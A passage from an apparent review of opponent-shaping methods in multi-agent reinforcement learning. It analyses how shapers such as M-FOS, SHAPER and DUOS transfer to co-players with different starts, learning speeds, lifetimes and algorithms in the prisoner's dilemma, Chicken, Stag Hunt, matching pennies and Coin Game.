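3. A recurrent network with 32 units reads all 45 numbers, together with the average reward for the episode and the four entries of DUOS's own payoff table. Its hidden state lasts for the whole lifetime.
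4. A second network takes the nine numbers for one state, plus the hidden state, and outputs a change between −1 and 1 in the log-odds of the first action there. (Log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 0 means a probability of one half.)
5. DUOS adds the five changes to its current log-odds and limits the results to between −12 and 12. It then refits the playing network, which has 1,314 parameters, to produce the new values.

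Refitting is necessary because the policy is stored in a network's weights rather than in a table that could be edited directly. With 1,314 weights and only five targets, many solutions exist, and the procedure is designed to find a small change that hits the targets. It takes three correction steps and keeps the best fit.

The estimate in step 2 replaces the table that M-FOS receives. If the co-player chose the first action $k$ times in $n$ visits to a state, the estimate is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Three times in four visits gives 0.67, and a state that never came up gets 0.5. A single estimate is noisy, but the recurrent network receives new estimates after every episode and can combine them.

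DUOS also runs the rule a second time with the names of the two actions swapped and averages the results, so the update cannot depend on which action is labeled as the first.

DUOS can change its log-odds of cooperating in any state by at most 1 per episode. Going from 50% to 99% cooperation in a state therefore takes at least five episodes, and going from 1% to 99% takes at least ten, a fifth of a tournament lifetime. M-FOS can replace its whole table after one episode, and SHAPER can change its behaviour between rounds. So even if DUOS recognised at once that its co-player had changed, it would respond gradually.

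Coin Game has too many states to adjust one by one, so Lee and colleagues use a more limited rule. It sorts play into nine scenarios, according to which coin each player last picked up, and multiplies the ordinary policy-gradient update in each scenario by a number between −1 and 1. After training, all the multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00. The rule had access to both players' pickups and a memory that lasted the whole lifetime, but it ended up as a plain learner that uses neither. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the form of the rule, which can only rescale an ordinary update.

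### What each shaper needs when it plays

The table covers the matrix games and shows what each shaper uses after training. All of them could use more information during training. For example, DUOS's training used exact expected payoffs to evaluate each update.

| Shaper | What it reads | What it carries between episodes | When its policy can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | Moves in the last round | Nothing | Never within a lifetime |
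| M-FOS | Both players' policy tables | Only the last pair of tables | After each episode |
| M-FOS-H | Its own table and the moves of the last episode | Only that table and record | After each episode |
| SHAPER | Its own observations, every round | Hidden state | Every round |
| COALA-PG agent | Its own observations, every round | Hidden state | Every round |
| DUOS | Moves and its own rewards in the last episode, its own policy and its own payoff table | Hidden state and playing network | After each episode, by a limited amount |

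Some of the other methods that Lee and colleagues tested require much more information. Their version of LOLA has both payoff tables, fits a model of the co-player's policy to its moves, and assumes that the co-player takes naive gradient steps. Reciprocator receives the co-player's policy and payoffs and plays 2,048 practice episodes before each update, or 40,960 practice rounds for every 20 that count towards the score. Even the naive learner reads its co-player's exact policy. DUOS had the highest mean reward in the prisoner's dilemma tournament with less information than any of these three, but two methods with similar scores in that tournament might still perform differently if they had the same information.

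### A co-player that suddenly stops learning

Khan and colleagues say that context should let a shaper adapt to a change in its co-player's learning rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, they tested an extreme case in which the naive learner stops updating its policy after two episodes. From then on, the shaper can no longer change that policy, so its best response is to earn as much as possible against it.

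SHAPER averaged −0.8 per round and its co-player −2.0. A version without context averaged −1.25 and its co-player −1.75. Khan and colleagues report that SHAPER changed its behaviour after its co-player stopped learning, defecting against frozen learners whether they were cooperative or not, while the Good Shepherd kept playing its shaping strategy even though the co-player could no longer be shaped. They give no score for the Good Shepherd, and they cite only its plot as evidence that the version without context fails to adapt.

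The scores imply cooperation rates, because a player earns $-2-p+2q$, where $p$ is its own rate of cooperation and $q$ is the co-player's. With context, SHAPER's result implies that it cooperated in 40% of rounds and its co-player in 80%. Without context, the rates are 42% for SHAPER and 58% for its co-player. The version with context therefore earned more because its co-player cooperated more, not because it defected more itself. The co-player may have cooperated more either because of what it learned in the two episodes before it froze or because of how its frozen policy responded to SHAPER's moves. This does not fit well with the account of SHAPER switching to defection. If SHAPER had defected in every round and still averaged −0.8, its co-player would have averaged −2.6.

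A larger uncertainty is whether SHAPER was trained against co-players that stop learning. According to a figure caption, such stops were new to the Good Shepherd, but neither the main text nor the appendix specifies whether they were new to SHAPER. If SHAPER was trained with them, the result shows that a shaper with memory can learn to handle stops, but not that it can handle a learning rule absent from its training. It might not have needed to detect the stop. If every training co-player froze after exactly two episodes, a recurrent network could count the episodes and change its behavior after the second.

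Even if the stops were new to SHAPER, it may not have detected that learning had ended. A rule such as "keep defecting as long as the co-player keeps cooperating" responds only to current behaviour, so it would exploit a cooperator that had stopped learning without using any information about how that co-player learns. A better test would use two co-players that behave identically up to some point and only then differ in how they learn, and would place the stop at a random time.

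The −0.8 is also hard to judge without a baseline. SHAPER averaged −0.1 against learners that kept learning, but a learner that freezes after two episodes may be harder for any opponent to exploit. Khan and colleagues do not report results for a shaper trained specifically on learners that freeze, which would show how much of the drop from −0.1 to −0.8 SHAPER could have avoided.

### Short and long episodes in matching pennies

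Khan and colleagues ran a second memory test in matching pennies. They reset SHAPER's hidden state after every episode, which removes context and leaves only history, and then varied the length of the episodes. (Their results table labels this version "without history", but the text makes clear that it lacks context.)

| Episode length | SHAPER | SHAPER without context |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.5 | 0.0 |
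| 100 rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When episodes last two rounds, a shaper whose memory is reset between episodes starts each one knowing nothing about the learner's current policy, and it sees only one round before its last move. SHAPER can remember from earlier episodes which action the learner was favoring. When episodes last 100 rounds, it doesn't need that memory, because the learner's policy stays fixed within an episode. It can estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.11 from the first 20 rounds, then use the estimate to exploit the learner in the remaining 80.

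Khan and colleagues conclude that history can sometimes encode the co-player's learning dynamics. It seems safer to conclude only that a long episode reveals the co-player's current policy, which is enough to score well in this game. The shaper could achieve the 100-round result without knowing how the learner will change next. Good results with long episodes are therefore little evidence about whether a shaper has identified its co-player's learning rule. The scores also come from training against naive learners, so they show how memory is useful against familiar learners but don't test whether it helps against unfamiliar ones.

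Coin Game is even less useful as a memory test, because the board shows some of what happened earlier. If both players and a coin are on the same square, for example, one player has almost certainly just taken the other's coin there. The Good Shepherd has no memory, yet it scored 5.44 per episode in Khan and colleagues' experiments, about as well as SHAPER's 4.63.

### What memory cannot supply

Training a shaper against a single learning rule does not reward it for telling rules apart. Recognising a much slower learner, for example, would not improve its score, because it never plays against one during training.

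Such a shaper may still succeed against a new rule. Its training co-players start from different policies, so training should favor tracking what the co-player is currently doing, and tracking may transfer even if the shaper doesn't recognize the rule. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner is cooperative enough, then begins to exploit it. If the switch depends on the learner's table, M-FOS will play tit-for-tat for longer against a slower learner. Tracking is not enough when the right move depends on what the co-player will do next, as it did for the two matching-pennies learners with identical tables and different step sizes.

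Training on several rules creates the missing incentive. The best possible shaper for a mixture of rules would weigh each rule $U$ by how well it explains the record $h$:

$$P(U\mid h)\;\propto\;\rho(U)\,P(h\mid U).$$

But a rule with $\rho(U)=0$ keeps a probability of zero however long the record grows, so even this ideal shaper would treat an unfamiliar learner as whichever familiar ones best fit the record. That may matter little if the co-player's step size is 12 and the largest in training was 10. It could be harmful if the co-player jumps straight to its best response, since the mixture may contain no gradient learner that behaves similarly. An actual network only approximates the ideal, and it may behave very differently on records unlike any in training.

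Memory also cannot store evidence that the shaper never collected. If both players have settled into defection, the record doesn't show how the co-player would now respond to cooperation. For a state that never came up, DUOS gives an estimate of 0.5 and a visit share of zero, which marks the 0.5 as a guess. M-FOS can read the co-player's response from the co-player's table. A shaper without the table has to cooperate a few times to find out, and it loses reward by doing so. Meta-training will teach it to do this only if its training co-players differed enough in their responses to make the information worth the lost reward.

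Access to tables also creates a weakness, because the tables in M-FOS's training are exact and so don't train the network to allow for errors. At deployment, M-FOS may have only an approximate table, like those that Lee and colleagues supplied for recurrent opponents. It would treat that table as exact, even though a co-player like SHAPER can change its behaviour within an episode in ways that no fixed table can represent.

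## The same kind of learner with a different start, speed or duration

As expected, shapers do well against naive learners that differ from their training partners only in starting policy, which is the mildest change they can face. The table gives rewards per round, with the standard deviation across learners, from Khan and colleagues' tests with 20 new learners in the matrix games.

| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma, shaper | Prisoner's dilemma, learner | Matching pennies, shaper |
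|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1 ± 0.02 | −2.8 ± 0.05 | 0.9 ± 0.02 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 ± 0.14 | −2.3 ± 0.14 | 0.8 ± 0.09 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 ± 0.03 | −1.3 ± 0.10 | 0.0 ± 0.01 |

The learner's starting policy makes little difference to any of the shapers. M-FOS also scored similarly across papers. In Lu and colleagues' experiments it averaged −0.51 and its learner −2.14. Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS twice with the same payoffs, and it averaged −0.48 one time and −0.47 the other. The shaper's training method seems to matter more than the learner's starting policy. M-FOS averaged −0.51 when trained with PPO, but only −0.75 against the same learner when trained with a genetic algorithm.

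Balaguer and colleagues tested the Good Shepherd on random starts in 12 symmetric two-player games. It matched the best of several standard strategies in 11 games and clearly beat all of those strategies in the prisoner's dilemma.

However, these starts are fairly similar. Lu and colleagues draw each of the learner's five log-odds from a standard normal distribution, which puts 95% of the starting probabilities between 0.12 and 0.88. Only about 3 in 1,000 are below 0.05 or above 0.95. A learner that starts almost certain to defect is therefore very rare in both training and testing.

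In Coin Game, Khan and colleagues used 100 learners, but it is hard to judge from their figures how much a learner's start affected the score. SHAPER's mean score is 4.63 with a stated standard deviation of 0.66, while an appendix gives a median of 3.46. A median can't be more than one standard deviation from the mean, so either the mean and median come from different runs or the 0.66 is something else, such as a standard error. If it is a standard error over the 100 learners, the standard deviation is ten times as large.

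### "Unseen co-players" in larger groups

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extends SHAPER to games with three to five players. A figure caption describes the shaper's partners as "unseen co-players", but apparently they were unseen only in that their networks had new starting weights. The paper never defines the phrase. Its training algorithm creates new co-players at the start of each lifetime, and its appendix lists a single set of PPO settings for them, with one learning rate.

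A harder test would be to put a shaper trained with two learners in a group with four. Souly and colleagues appear to have trained a separate shaper for each group size instead. A single SHAPER exploited its co-players in every three-player game, but its advantage in total welfare over naive learning shrank as the groups grew. It had the most trouble in Stag Hunt and in a version of the tragedy of the commons, where players benefit from cooperating only if enough of them do so at once.

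The difficulty depends on the threshold as well as the number of players. In the tragedy of the commons, three players have to cooperate whether the group has four members or five. If players choose at random, a group of four reaches that threshold 31% of the time and a group of five reaches it 50% of the time.

Souly and colleagues also put several shapers in the same group. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When there were more, they exploited the remaining learners too heavily. The shapers had evolved together and never met shapers from another group, so this did not test them against unfamiliar shapers either.

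### Language models with different starting policies

Garcia Segura and colleagues used copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, as both the shaper and the learner. Each played by writing a single letter, and the model's initial preference depended on which letters stood for the two actions. To set the learner's starting policy, the researchers searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for those that made the learner choose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

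The match was only approximate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner meant to cooperate half the time cooperated with an average probability of 0.66 across the five situations it could face. The least cooperative learner averaged 0.33.

The shapers scored almost the same from every start. On average, they earned 3.97 out of a possible 4 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.98 out of 1 in matching pennies and 2.98 out of 3 in Chicken.

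Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each learner, so this was not a test of transfer. They also adjusted the training settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, PPO's limit on each policy change was 0.2 for the shaper facing the most cooperative learner and 0.0001 for the one facing the least cooperative. The results show that the training method can work for learners with several starting points, but not that a single trained shaper can work against all of them. The shapers facing less cooperative learners kept cooperating for longer before exploiting them, but these shapers were trained separately, so the difference doesn't show that one shaper can adapt.

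These scores also differ from most others in this literature because they were measured after training, when each shaper played 100 games against the learner it had trained with. A reward of 3.97 therefore reflects the pair's final behaviour and excludes what the shaper gave up during training. The shaper still earned 3.97 in the prisoner's dilemma when the same pairs played games of 50 or 100 rounds instead of 20. This shows that the pair's final behaviour was stable, but it doesn't test the shaper against a new learner.

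Garcia Segura and colleagues did produce extreme starts in one robustness check. When they listed the two actions in reverse order in the prompt, both models began by choosing the first action in about 99% of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, some runs never moved away from mutual cooperation or mutual swerving. Training worked again only after they added a temporary bonus for varied play, and even then one Chicken run stayed stuck. If near-certain starting policies can make a shaper's training fail, they may also cause problems for a trained shaper that has never encountered one.

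### A faster learner

The clearest test of an unseen speed was in Lee and colleagues' tournament, where DUOS played a naive learner with a step size of 25. It had trained against naive learners with a step size of 3, and later with step sizes from 1 to 10, half of them below about 3.2.

A short calculation shows how large this change is. Suppose the learner starts with a 50% chance of cooperating in every situation, and consider what it does after a round of mutual defection. One update changes its log-odds of cooperating there by

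step size × share of rounds in that situation × p(1 − p) × gain from cooperating.

Against a player who always defects, the learner loses 1 point by cooperating, and about 48% of rounds follow mutual defection. At step size 25, the change is 25 × 0.48 × 0.25 × (−1) = −3. Against tit-for-tat, the learner loses 1 point now by cooperating but gains 0.96 × 3.5 points in the next round, a net gain of 2.36. Only 23% of rounds follow mutual defection here, so the change is about +3.4.

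| Step size | Chance of cooperating after one episode against constant defection | After one episode against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 53% |
| 3 | 41% | 60% |
| 10 | 23% | 80% |
| 25 | 5% | 97% |

At step size 25, a single episode can nearly determine what the learner does. The learner can also change faster than DUOS, whose own log-odds move by at most 1 per episode.

DUOS nonetheless averaged 3.96 per round over the lifetime, compared with 0.90 for the learner. Both players cooperated in about half the rounds at first, but the learner's cooperation then rose to 92.9% while DUOS's fell to 16.4%.

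Lee and colleagues did not train a version of DUOS at step size 25, so the loss from transfer is unknown. M-FOS, which they did train on a learner with that step size, earned 3.88. Comparing the two gives no sign that the unfamiliar speed made DUOS earn less, but the comparison is imperfect because M-FOS is a different method.

The frozen-policy control described earlier, in which the learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, suggests that the fast learner was not simply easy to exploit. Freezing the policy lowered its average over the whole lifetime from 3.96 to 1.42 per round. All five separately trained versions of DUOS showed this drop, each over 128 lifetimes. The learner did better against the frozen policy, averaging 1.15 instead of 0.90.

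It is less clear what prepared DUOS for the faster learner. The later training stages widened the range of step sizes, but they also added new kinds of opponents. Before those stages, when DUOS had trained only at step size 3, it averaged almost the same score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament (2.16, compared with 2.18 afterwards). That average covers eight opponents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of speed, but it gives no reason to think the wider range was essential.

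M-FOS faced a larger change of speed in matching pennies, more or less by accident. Lee and colleagues trained it against a learner with a step size of 2.5, following the original settings, then tested it against the same learner at 25. It earned 0.47 per round, compared with 0.19 in a check at its training speed. The lifetimes and episodes also differed between the two tests, but the earlier matching-pennies arithmetic would suggest an increase, since a learner that reacts more strongly gives the shaper more to exploit. The higher score is therefore compatible with imperfect transfer, because an M-FOS trained at step size 25 might have earned much more than 0.47.

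DUOS earned only 0.19 against the fast learner in matching pennies, even though its training speeds were closer to the test speed. DUOS's updates are capped, so unlike M-FOS it can't completely reverse its policy after one episode, which may explain the low score.

### The rebuilt COALA-PG

Lee and colleagues' reconstruction of COALA-PG did much worse than DUOS against the fast learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The reconstruction earned 2.02 per round, barely more than the learner's 1.93. Both scores are above the payoff of 1 for mutual defection but well below the 3 for mutual cooperation.

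The method had learned to shape the kind of learner it trained with. In Lee and colleagues' check on naive learners alone, it reached a return of about 1.4, when 0.40 was enough to pass. But several things changed between training and the tournament:

- In training, the learner estimated its gradient from 16 sampled games. In the tournament, it used the exact gradient.
- The learning rates, 0.005 in training and 1 in the tournament, apply to different kinds of update, so the ratio between them doesn't measure the change in speed.
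- Lifetimes went from 20 episodes of 10 rounds to 50 episodes of 20.
- The tournament version of the shaper took one optimisation step per training iteration where the original settings specify eight.

Any of these could explain the low score. The score suggests that success against one payoff-climbing learner may not carry over to another, but it is not evidence that COALA-PG in particular fails when the learner speeds up.

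### No sweep of learning speeds

The obvious experiment is to freeze one shaper and test it against the same learner at many step sizes. Balaguer and colleagues, however, used a single step size of 10 for the Good Shepherd's learner in all 12 matrix games. Lu and colleagues set it to 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.1 in matching pennies, and Souly and colleagues list a single learning rate. Khan and colleagues tried four learning rates for the co-player, from 0.0025 to 1, while tuning the shapers' training. None of these four papers, nor those by Lee and colleagues and Garcia Segura and colleagues, reports a sweep with a frozen shaper.

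SHAPER's best result, in the prisoner's dilemma, could depend heavily on the learner's learning rate, which nobody varied after training. Khan and colleagues chose a rate of 1, the highest they tried. The learner made eight optimisation steps after each episode, and with their optimiser a single step could change its log-odds by about 1. The final scores of −0.1 for SHAPER and −2.8 for the learner imply that SHAPER cooperated in about 10% of rounds and the learner in nearly all of them. The learner could have earned at least −2 by always defecting. One likely explanation is that it had become so certain to cooperate that its gradient had almost vanished. A slower learner might not get stuck like this.

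A shaper should also behave differently against slow learners. In Lee and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a learner with a step size of 0.1 would go from 50% cooperation to only about 66% after 50 episodes against tit-for-tat. By a rough calculation, tit-for-tat would earn 2.4 per round over those episodes and constant defection would earn 2.7, so patiently encouraging such a learner to cooperate would be a mistake. Khan and colleagues tested the extreme case, a learner that stops learning altogether, with the ambiguous results described earlier. Lee and colleagues report no DUOS results for step sizes between 0 and 1.

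### Shorter and longer lifetimes

Shortening the lifetime can lower a shaper's reward even if the learner behaves exactly as before. Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER for the prisoner's dilemma on lifetimes of 100 episodes with 100 rounds each. Lee and colleagues trained a SHAPER agent in the same format, then tested it on 50 episodes of 20 rounds each. Its reward per round fell from 3.63 to 2.67, which is below the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation.

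As a control, Lee and colleagues also trained SHAPER directly in the short format, where it averaged 2.97. The measured loss from transfer is therefore only 0.30 of the 0.96 drop, and the rest remained after retraining. The true loss from transfer could be larger, because the retrained SHAPER may not have been as good as possible. Its average was below the 3.15 they required, and only one of its three training runs met that threshold. They also trained it for 1,000 generations, as in the original code, while the original paper lists 5,000.

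The drop may not reflect any change in SHAPER's behaviour. If the first 50 episodes go the same way in both formats and average 2.67, the last 50 would have to average 4.59 for all 100 to average 3.63. That is possible, since the maximum is 5 and Khan and colleagues' score of −0.1 corresponds to about 4.8 on this scale. In that case, SHAPER would have shaped the learner as before but lost the later 50 episodes, in which it would have scored higher. The shorter episodes may also have contributed, because they give the learner less data for each update and SHAPER less time to infer the learner's current policy. The test changed the number and length of episodes together, so it cannot separate these explanations.

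DUOS was better prepared for short lifetimes. It trained on 100 episodes, but its training objective averaged its results over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, so each policy from the first ten episodes counted about 16 times as much as each policy after the fiftieth. A strategy that paid off only late in the lifetime would have scored badly. The length of its 50-episode tournament was therefore hardly new. Even after ten episodes, DUOS had the highest average in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, at 1.95 per round.

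Longer lifetimes seem to be easier for shapers. Khan and colleagues let new learners play against their frozen shapers for 5,000 episodes in Coin Game. The training lifetimes had apparently lasted 600 episodes, though muddled captions in the appendix make this uncertain. SHAPER's score per episode rose from 4.63 in the standard test to 5.21 in the long one, while its co-player's fell from −3.35 to −4.84. Even with thousands of extra updates, the learner did not escape exploitation. The Good Shepherd's score barely changed, from 5.44 to 5.38, although its co-player's recovered slightly, from −4.17 to −3.31.

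A similar test used a larger grid game, where players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting and then meet to play the prisoner's dilemma with the mix of tokens they hold. Lifetimes lasted about 500 episodes in training and 1,000 in the test. SHAPER's score fell from 22.44 to 21.94 and its co-player's rose from 21.49 to 22.40, so the co-player did slightly better but the outcome was much the same.

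A recurrent network like SHAPER can drift when it runs for much longer than it did in training. In these tests, SHAPER evidently did not drift enough to lower its score. But extra episodes at the end of a lifetime mostly test whether a shaper can keep doing what already works. They don't test whether it can shape a learner's behaviour in less time than it had in training.

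## Co-players that run a different algorithm, including other shapers

### M-FOS against LOLA

Lu and colleagues reported that M-FOS exploits LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS averaged −0.73 per round and LOLA averaged −2.09, which is less than LOLA would have earned by always defecting. LOLA had looked hard to exploit before this, because Foerster and colleagues had tried a version of LOLA that anticipates another LOLA agent's update, and it gained nothing over ordinary LOLA.

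That M-FOS was trained with the genetic algorithm. When Lu and colleagues used PPO instead, M-FOS averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02. The scores from the two versions imply that M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, cooperating in about 36% of rounds while LOLA cooperated in about 82%. With PPO, both cooperated in about 97% of rounds.

The paper's main results table shows only the better of the two training methods for each opponent, so it lists −0.73 against LOLA and −0.51 against the naive learner, although neither method achieved both. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) reports −1.02 for both players when M-FOS plays LOLA, which agrees with the PPO result. M-FOS can therefore exploit LOLA, but not reliably.

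In Chicken, LOLA earned 0.87 and M-FOS earned −0.94. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, and M-FOS, which had to begin from a random policy, mostly gave way. Lu and colleagues then let M-FOS learn its opening policy as well, and it earned 0.5 while LOLA earned −1.5. Only a crash lowers the players' combined payoff in this game, by 200, so a combined −1.0 means that they crashed in about 0.5% of rounds. LOLA must have given way in nearly all the others. LOLA used the same learning rule both times, and the result reversed because M-FOS could now commit first.

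None of these scores measures transfer, because Lu and colleagues trained a separate M-FOS on each opponent. They show how well M-FOS can do against LOLA after many lifetimes of practice against it. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that such practice requires repeatedly resetting the opponent's policy, which they consider unrealistic when interests partly conflict. If they are right, a shaper that meets a new algorithm will usually have to rely on what it learned against other opponents.

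For some time, nobody seems to have treated playing a frozen, trained shaper against a different learning algorithm as the natural comparison. Cooijmans and colleagues developed MeVa, a learner that estimates the long-run value of a pair of policies and follows the gradient of that estimate. They did not play it against M-FOS, explaining that this would require training the two together and that it was unclear how to do so fairly. They could instead have frozen an M-FOS trained on naive learners and played it against MeVa.

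### The DUOS tournament

In Lee and colleagues' tournament, most pairings matched a frozen shaper with an algorithm it had not trained against.

| Entrant | Meta-trained on | Training runs | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies, exploiters | 5 | All five |
| M-FOS | Naive learners | 5 | All five |
| SHAPER | Naive learners | 3 | All five |
| M-FOS-H | Naive learners | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies |
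| COALA-PG | Naive learners | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| LOLA | Nothing | None | The four matrix games |
| POLA | Nothing | None | The four matrix games |
| Reciprocator | Nothing | None | All except matching pennies |
| Naive learner | Nothing | None | All five |

In Coin Game, DUOS and M-FOS had three training runs instead of five. M-FOS and SHAPER were trained separately for each game. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS instead used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, so its scores there reflect an unfamiliar game as well as unfamiliar opponents.

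LOLA is the version described earlier, which fits a model of its co-player and assumes the co-player is a naive learner. POLA, from Zhao, Lu and colleagues' 2022 paper, does the same. The main difference is that POLA penalises changes in behaviour instead of parameters.

Reciprocator makes no assumption about how its co-player learns. It is an ordinary reinforcement learner with an extra reward for returning favours and injuries. As Zhou and colleagues define it, the agent keeps a running balance $B$ of how much the co-player's actions have raised or lowered its own expected return, minus its own effect on the co-player's. In round $t$ the extra reward is

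$$r_t = B_{t-1}\times(\text{effect of its current action on the co-player's expected return}).$$

When the co-player has done more good than harm, $B$ is positive and the agent gains reward by helping it, whereas a negative $B$ rewards hurting it. Any co-player that learns from its own rewards should then find that kindness increases them, whatever algorithm it uses.

In the matrix games, each pair of training runs played 128 lifetimes of 50 episodes, with 20 rounds per episode. Matching five runs of M-FOS against five of DUOS therefore produced 3,200 lifetimes. In Coin Game, a lifetime had 16 episodes of 16 steps, with 512 games in parallel, and each pair of runs played eight lifetimes in each seat. An entrant's score is its mean reward per round, averaged equally over its opponents, excluding self-play. To combine games, Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best entrant in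 each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

On that combined scale, DUOS scored highest (0.815), followed by SHAPER (0.713), M-FOS (0.614) and the naive learner (0.391). The other entrants missed at least one game. The individual pairings are much more informative about transfer.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Each cell gives the shaper's reward per round, then its co-player's. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1.

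| Co-player | M-FOS | SHAPER | DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.88 / 1.08 | 3.53 / 1.57 | 3.96 / 0.90 |
| LOLA | 1.66 / 1.53 | 1.92 / 1.77 | 2.58 / 2.76 |
| POLA | 1.43 / 1.36 | 1.61 / 1.59 | 1.28 / 1.48 |
| Reciprocator | 2.61 / 1.55 | 2.39 / 1.83 | 2.53 / 1.82 |
| COALA-PG | 1.25 / 1.18 | 1.34 / 1.36 | 1.61 / 1.62 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.05 / 1.04 | 1.29 / 1.38 | 1.83 / 2.09 |
| M-FOS | – | 1.35 / 1.42 | 1.73 / 2.00 |
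| SHAPER | 1.42 / 1.35 | – | 1.93 / 2.13 |
| DUOS | 2.00 / 1.73 | 2.13 / 1.93 | – |
| Mean | 1.91 | 1.94 | 2.18 |

M-FOS earned 3.88 against the kind of learner it had trained against and no more than 2.61 against any other opponent. SHAPER showed the same pattern. Reciprocator was the only unfamiliar opponent that either exploited much.

The combined rewards show that both shapers in these pairs defected in most rounds. A round of mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points, a one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. M-FOS and SHAPER together averaged 2.77 points per round, which is only possible if they both defected in 74% to 81% of rounds. For M-FOS and M-FOS-H, the figure is about 97%. Both pairs ended up roughly where two naive learners would have, neither cooperating nor exploiting each other.

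M-FOS earned more than its co-player in all eight pairings but finished fourth. Many of these wins were tiny and came at low rewards, such as 1.05 to 1.04. DUOS finished first despite losing six of its eight pairings, because its co-players cooperated more.

The LOLA pairing allows the best estimate of the loss from transfer, because Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against LOLA after training it on LOLA. Converted approximately to the scale used here, it scored 2.9 with PPO and 3.5 with the genetic algorithm. An M-FOS trained on naive learners earned 1.66 against LOLA, so the loss is about 1.3 to 1.9 points per round. This estimate is rough because Lu and colleagues' LOLA read its co-player's policy directly instead of fitting a model, and their lifetimes had 100 episodes instead of 50.

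In this tournament, the naive learner earned 2.60 against LOLA and DUOS earned 2.58, so LOLA being a difficult partner does not fully explain why LOLA and M-FOS both defected in at least 60% of their rounds. One likely explanation is that M-FOS had learned to exploit co-players once they became cooperative. A naive learner keeps cooperating for a while when exploited, but LOLA chooses its updates partly to make defection unprofitable for its co-player.

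M-FOS also did badly against itself, with the second-lowest self-play score of the nine entrants in the prisoner's dilemma, just above M-FOS-H. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained pairs of M-FOS agents with Lu and colleagues' self-play curriculum, which begins with naive learners and gradually replaces them with the other M-FOS agent. Those pairs averaged 2.99 out of 3. M-FOS can therefore cooperate with another shaper, but it doesn't learn to when trained on naive learners alone.

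### Chicken and Stag Hunt

Against naive learners, M-FOS and SHAPER each earned between 3.8 and 3.9 out of a possible 4 in both Chicken and Stag Hunt. When they played each other, their results in Chicken were very different from their results in Stag Hunt.

| Pairing | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS / naive learner | 3.91 / 0.98 | 3.93 / 3.94 |
| SHAPER / naive learner | 3.92 / 0.98 | 3.82 / 3.85 |
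| M-FOS / SHAPER | 0.06 / 0.26 | 3.97 / 3.97 |

In Chicken, a shaper does best when it goes straight and its co-player swerves. A naive learner soon learns to swerve against a player who always goes straight, so both M-FOS and SHAPER learned to go straight. When they played each other, both kept going straight, and their combined score was 0.32 per round. A crash pays nothing and any other outcome gives the pair at least 5 points, so they crashed in about 94% of rounds. Either could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by always swerving.

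In Stag Hunt, both players do best when both hunt stag, so the habit that M-FOS and SHAPER learned by playing naive learners also worked well with another shaper. Each earned 3.97, which is almost perfect, but this is weak evidence of skill at shaping an unfamiliar co-player, because two agents that always hunt stag would have earned 4.

How much a shaper loses when it fails to transfer therefore depends on the game. Training on naive learners teaches a shaper to push for the outcome that is best for itself. If its co-player pushes for the same outcome, the shaper loses nothing. If they push for conflicting outcomes, each player does its part for its own outcome but not for the other's, and they receive the game's payoff for that combination of actions. That payoff is 2 points less than for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and 3 points less than for mutual swerving in Chicken.

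The clash can lead to much larger losses. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, where each player gets −100 in a crash, crashing in 94% of rounds would give an average of about −94. In their experiments, LOLA averaged −85.96 against itself, although heading straight had worked well against naive learners, where LOLA averaged 0.94 and the learners −0.97.

The same analysis explains why DUOS earned only 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.07 against SHAPER in Chicken: neither side yielded. Against LOLA, which yielded more readily, DUOS earned 2.44 and LOLA 2.54. In Stag Hunt, DUOS out-earned all six opponents but finished fifth of seven, because a player can out-earn another in that game only by hunting hare while the other hunts stag. Much of this shortfall came from using a rule learned in another game. When Lee and colleagues trained DUOS on Stag Hunt, it earned 3.67 instead of 3.42 against the five opponents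 in the original field, which did not include SHAPER.

### Matching pennies

The players in matching pennies have no common interest, but either can guarantee an average score of 0 by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. A shaper that averages below 0 would therefore have done better by playing at random than by trying to outguess its co-player.

M-FOS averaged 0.47 against the naive learner and −0.35 against SHAPER. The naive learner, which M-FOS had trained to exploit, lost only 0.13 to SHAPER, so M-FOS was the easier of the two to exploit. This is unsurprising, since M-FOS had only an approximate table of SHAPER's policy, while SHAPER could observe M-FOS for a few rounds of each episode and exploit it in the rest.

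M-FOS transferred much better to LOLA, winning 0.16 per round from it. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS won 0.19 from LOLA after training against it. But this comparison probably makes transfer look better than it was, because the LOLA in the tournament used larger steps than the naive learner M-FOS had trained against, and a co-player that reacts more strongly can usually be exploited for more.

SHAPER came first in this game, with an average of 0.12, and DUOS came second with 0.07. DUOS didn't lose to any opponent, partly because of its extra training against exploiters. But three of its six wins were by less than 0.03, and in each of those pairings at least one of its five training runs failed to win.

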